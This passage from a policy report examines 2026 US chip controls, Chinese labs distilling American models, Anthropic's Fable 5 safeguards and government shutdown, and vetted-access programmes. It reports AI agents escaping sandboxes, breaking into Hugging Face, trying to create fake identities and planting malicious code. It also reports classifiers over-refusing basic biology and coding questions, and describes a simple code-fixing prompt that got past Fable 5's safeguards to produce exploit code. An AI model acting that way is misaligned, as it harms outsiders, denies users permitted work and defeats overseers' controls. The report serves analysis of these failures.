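Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so rates about 16,000, which puts the threshold at

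12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the same figure, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. On the assumptions above, a Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still fine-tune a model on copied answers, but would need nearly a year to pretrain one. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work across several sites, because data centres that share their workload count as one.

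Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future American chips. That threat is serious for operators that want to grow, but much less so for those that already have all the chips they need. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Operators may challenge some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

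The market seems to have reacted before the deadline. According to The Business Times, Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% from its end-of-October level. A loss of Chinese customers would lower the price, though other factors could also have caused the drop.

At the same time, the government repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for AI model weights that it had never enforced. It now regulates the chips used to train models more strictly than before, but has no special export category for the trained models.

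### The delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

On November 26, Reuters reported delays at two leading Chinese laboratories. Its anonymous sources blamed two different American measures. The Business Times carried the story, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives further details.

| Delay | Cause, according to the sources | Status in late November |
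|---|---|---|
| Z.AI misses its November date for GLM-5.5 | Partly tougher safeguards against distillation | Had happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | New rule on remote computing | Forecast |
| Moonshot's work slows by an unstated amount | Tougher safeguards against distillation | Had happened |
| Moonshot's major releases come 12 months apart or more, instead of six | Complete loss of overseas computing | Forecast, if the loss occurs |

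The dates support this division. The rule had been in force for a week when the story appeared, and existing customers could keep their overseas chips for months, so it can explain little of a delay that had already happened. Older chip controls may still have contributed. As the invented laboratory above illustrates, a company that can no longer buy good answers has to generate more of its own data, which takes chips.

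The delay may have other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.AI's GLM-5.4, and a company can easily miss a deadline on a model that much larger. The claim that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 comes from one person, who called them a partial cause. People at a company that misses a deadline may also prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic rather than their own engineers.

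The rule threatens Moonshot more than Z.AI, which has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, and Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips overseas were crucial to Kimi K3. According to Constantin, Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If it still loses all overseas access, Kimi K4 would be delayed by six months, to around mid-2027. American models improving at 14 points a year on the ECI would gain another 7 points in that time, more than the whole gap in the summer of 2026.

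After safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot from GPT and Claude, it began distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become attractive substitutes. The safeguards therefore redirected at least part of the leakage. One developer's safeguards do little to protect capabilities that a competitor also sells, and Moonshot would not need an account to use a model that Meta had released with open weights.

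The delays are an early test of Lambert's argument that distillation mostly provides a starting point. If laboratories that lost access to American models fell further behind than their chip shortage could explain, that would count against the argument. So far Moonshot and Z.AI have lost only part of their access, and only GLM-5.5 has missed a reported date, by weeks. The test will be more informative in 2027, but by then the chip rule will make it harder to separate the effects of lost access from those of the chip shortage.

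### Fable 5's launch limits

Anthropic built restrictions against rivals into Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of frontier language models, including attempts at distillation. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's second-best model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work.

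Chan's prediction looks too strong. Three US agencies later said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, although the dates make it doubtful that the data helped much. A filter can recognise questions about how to train a language model, but it is much worse at catching someone who wants to copy a model's coding ability, because that person would send the same software repair requests as thousands of paying customers.

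The limits angered AI researchers around the world, and Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan within days. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the controversy was over Fable 5 giving worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. Academics who study how training makes models unsafe have to ask about training, so a restriction aimed at a rival laboratory also affected people whose work developers need.

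### The directive and the shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept selling its other models.

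Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. A business with a Canadian programmer in Boston therefore had to consider who could access Fable 5, including through internal tools that automatically sent it requests.

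Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic understood the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and cutting off foreigners protected nobody from a skill that Kimi K2.7 also had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can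 check it because most of the models it named were on general sale. The government has not published its reasons, and it may have worried less about these flaws than about what else the technique might unlock.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

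### What the release taught and the shutdown cost

Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's report of the bypass reached the government within three days of launch. This is not clearly a success for public release, because the bypass was found by researchers at a company that sold Fable 5 through its cloud and belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted partners. Anthropic could have given them the same safeguarded model privately and perhaps received the same report without a crisis.

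Customers mostly revealed the opposite error, harmless requests being blocked. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many such requests, and the new one blocked more. Days after the model's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted routine coding. In September, Anthropic said that its newest models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60% less often per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customer complaints very likely helped Anthropic find these mistakes, but it could also have found many of them by running the classifiers over recorded conversations with older models, much as OpenAI replayed old conversations (section 2). The percentages do not show how many harmful requests the looser filters now let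 through.

The episode also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last two, since asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. The draft does not yet explain how to combine the scores, which would have been necessary in June to judge the technique's overall severity.

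The shutdown lasted 19 days. During that time Anthropic learned nothing new from Fable 5's users, and its foreign employees could not legally use the model even for safety work. The measure was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software lost it for two weeks. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 access for many partners, including foreign ones.

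The shutdown probably stopped rivals from copying Fable 5 for those 19 days. Uren concedes that controls of this kind would have worked against distillation, but only because they kept everyone from using the models. Copiers could still use Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale, so the shutdown only kept them from learning what they could get from Fable 5 but not from Opus 4.8. The government had not designed the order to stop distillation, so this is a poor test of controls designed for that purpose, but it does indicate that banning one model achieves little while closely related models stay on sale.

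Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to plan for models that can disappear suddenly, either by using open models they control or by avoiding the newest models. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, switching to open models could send customers to the companies the controls are meant to hold back. DeepLearning.AI adds that other countries now have a stronger reason to build their own frontier models. In the race models of section 3, additional competitors raised the danger more than disclosure did.

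### Programmes for vetted users

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026) that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human bug hunters would struggle to find. It could also write the code to exploit them. OpenAI planned to offer a similar model to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

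By summer, restricted release had become common for the strongest models. According to DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had to preview GPT-5.6 for the government before releasing it more widely in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, and introduced new safety practices because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI limited Astra's release in September.

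These programmes leak much less than general sale. All seven Chinese campaigns that Anthropic described in September targeted generally available models, not Mythos. This may be partly because Fable 5 was nearly as capable in general and much easier to access. If developers sold no such alternative, copiers would have more reason to steal a Glasswing partner's credentials.

Developers also learned much about safety from restricted models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists failures that emerged in testing. OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had escaped sandboxes. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert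 malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Section 2 suggested that developers keep a record of who first exposed each serious failure. The cases from 2026 allow a partial one:

| Failure or misuse | Who exposed it | Could narrower access have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of sandboxes and into other systems | Developers' own tests | Yes, no customers took part |
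| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take unsanctioned actions | UK government testers | Yes, with access for outside testers |
| A simple prompt gets past Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers | Probably, with vetted partners |
| Filters block honest work | Ordinary customers | Partly, from recorded conversations |
| Spies, propagandists and covert biology platforms use Claude | Anthropic's monitoring, tips from outside | Mostly not |

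The failures that worry developers most about highly capable agents are near the top of the table, among those they can still learn about under a restricted release. A developer that restricts a model mainly loses knowledge of how strangers behave, including people who would misuse the model and people it might harm in private conversation. It can still get much of that knowledge from weaker models on general sale. However, the table covers only failures that somebody noticed, and the public may be the first to encounter a kind of failure that no tester has thought of.

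Restricting who can use a model also does not stop it from harming outsiders. A model attacked Hugging Face, which was not one of its customers. A vetted access programme keeps rivals from buying a model's answers, but the developer still needs secure test environments to protect everyone else.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

A developer can go further and not release a model at all. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system called "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was noticeably better than earlier models, but the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

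By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists the options that staff were debating: keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited set of outsiders, or stop training stronger models. Neither company has announced that it will do any of these. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

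Keeping the strongest models internal would end distillation and outside probing of them, but rivals could still hire staff or steal weights. Rivals would also still know something about the hidden models. Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2, and Beijing as well as Washington could learn from the November report that both companies had much stronger systems than they sold. If a developer uses its hidden model to write training data for its next public one, the public model may also gain some of the hidden model's ability, which rivals can then copy. This would take longer than copying the hidden model directly and would probably teach them less.

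The effect on safety depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI's staff discovered without outside help that its long-running model would break out of a sandbox, and employees can find more failures of that kind. But according to Faisal's summary, the strongest models sometimes cannot be controlled even in internal tests. In those cases, keeping a model inside the company mainly protects against users, not against the model. Outsiders would also not know whether the developer had noticed a failure or fixed it. Government testers could fill part of this gap, and Anthropic has promised American officials earlier access to its models, with staff to help test them. If a developer ended that access as well, a rival government could not tell whether the company had paused or was racing in secret.

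### Legal remedies

Checking customers' identities is the most direct legal response to copying, but the June shutdown showed that developers were unprepared to do it. Nationality is a bad criterion because a Chinese laboratory can work through an American's account, and a rule against foreigners excludes a British safety researcher. Checking which company is behind an account would target copying better, but the grey market already has ways to get around identity checks.

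Legal protection against distillation is weak. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that copying a model's behaviour is not theft of the model. Copyright does not fit, because a copier does not get the developer's code and an AI system cannot be the author of its answers. Training on text does not by itself use a patented method. A model's ordinary answers are not trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them.

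Sokhansanj considers one precedent that might help developers, *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anyone could request online. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Sokhansanj grants that developers' trade-secret argument would be stronger if copiers obtained full hidden reasoning, and wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, but this doesn't establish that they succeeded.

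The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, offers developers a better chance in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough for liability, but getting around a barrier may be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to take protected records from a public website. A laboratory that opens false accounts after a developer has banned it is closer to those defendants than to a customer who breaks the terms.

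Two bills would add to these powers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would allow sanctions against foreign copiers of American models. The Remote Access Security Act, which the full House passed by 369 votes to 22, would restrict the rental of advanced chips through the cloud. The Commerce Department has since addressed such rentals in its November rule.

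Sokhansanj favours a measured response. The government would help companies share information about fraudulent accounts and protect them from antitrust claims when they do. CAISI would study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, and whether free open-weight models already provide the same help. Congress would not create a new property right in models' answers, since such a right would let companies learn from everyone else's text while stopping others from learning from theirs. American companies also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The companies asking for stricter rules are not neutral either, since developers of closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

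One of Sokhansanj's supporting arguments is weaker than the rest because it relies on a count that is only a minimum, as section 6 explained. He notes that DeepSeek had few exchanges with Claude but is among China's strongest developers, which might mean that copying matters little.

Uren is more pessimistic. He expects almost any restriction short of a total ban to fail, because selling American AI to Chinese customers is too lucrative. Punishing particular companies seems more promising to him, and Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States. But Uren doubts that Washington will risk its wider relationship with Beijing. By his account, in June 2026 the administration was ready to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, but did not do so because it wanted to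 avoid raising tensions.

The November delays count partly against Uren's argument. If Reuters' sources are right, safeguards slowed two well-funded laboratories without a total ban. But the safeguards came from the developers rather than the law, and Moonshot found other models to copy, much as Uren would expect. None of the legal remedies deals well with the trade in logs. A laboratory that buys recorded conversations from a transfer station hasn't opened a false account or bypassed a barrier, so a developer would have to pursue the seller, who is usually beyond the reach of American courts.
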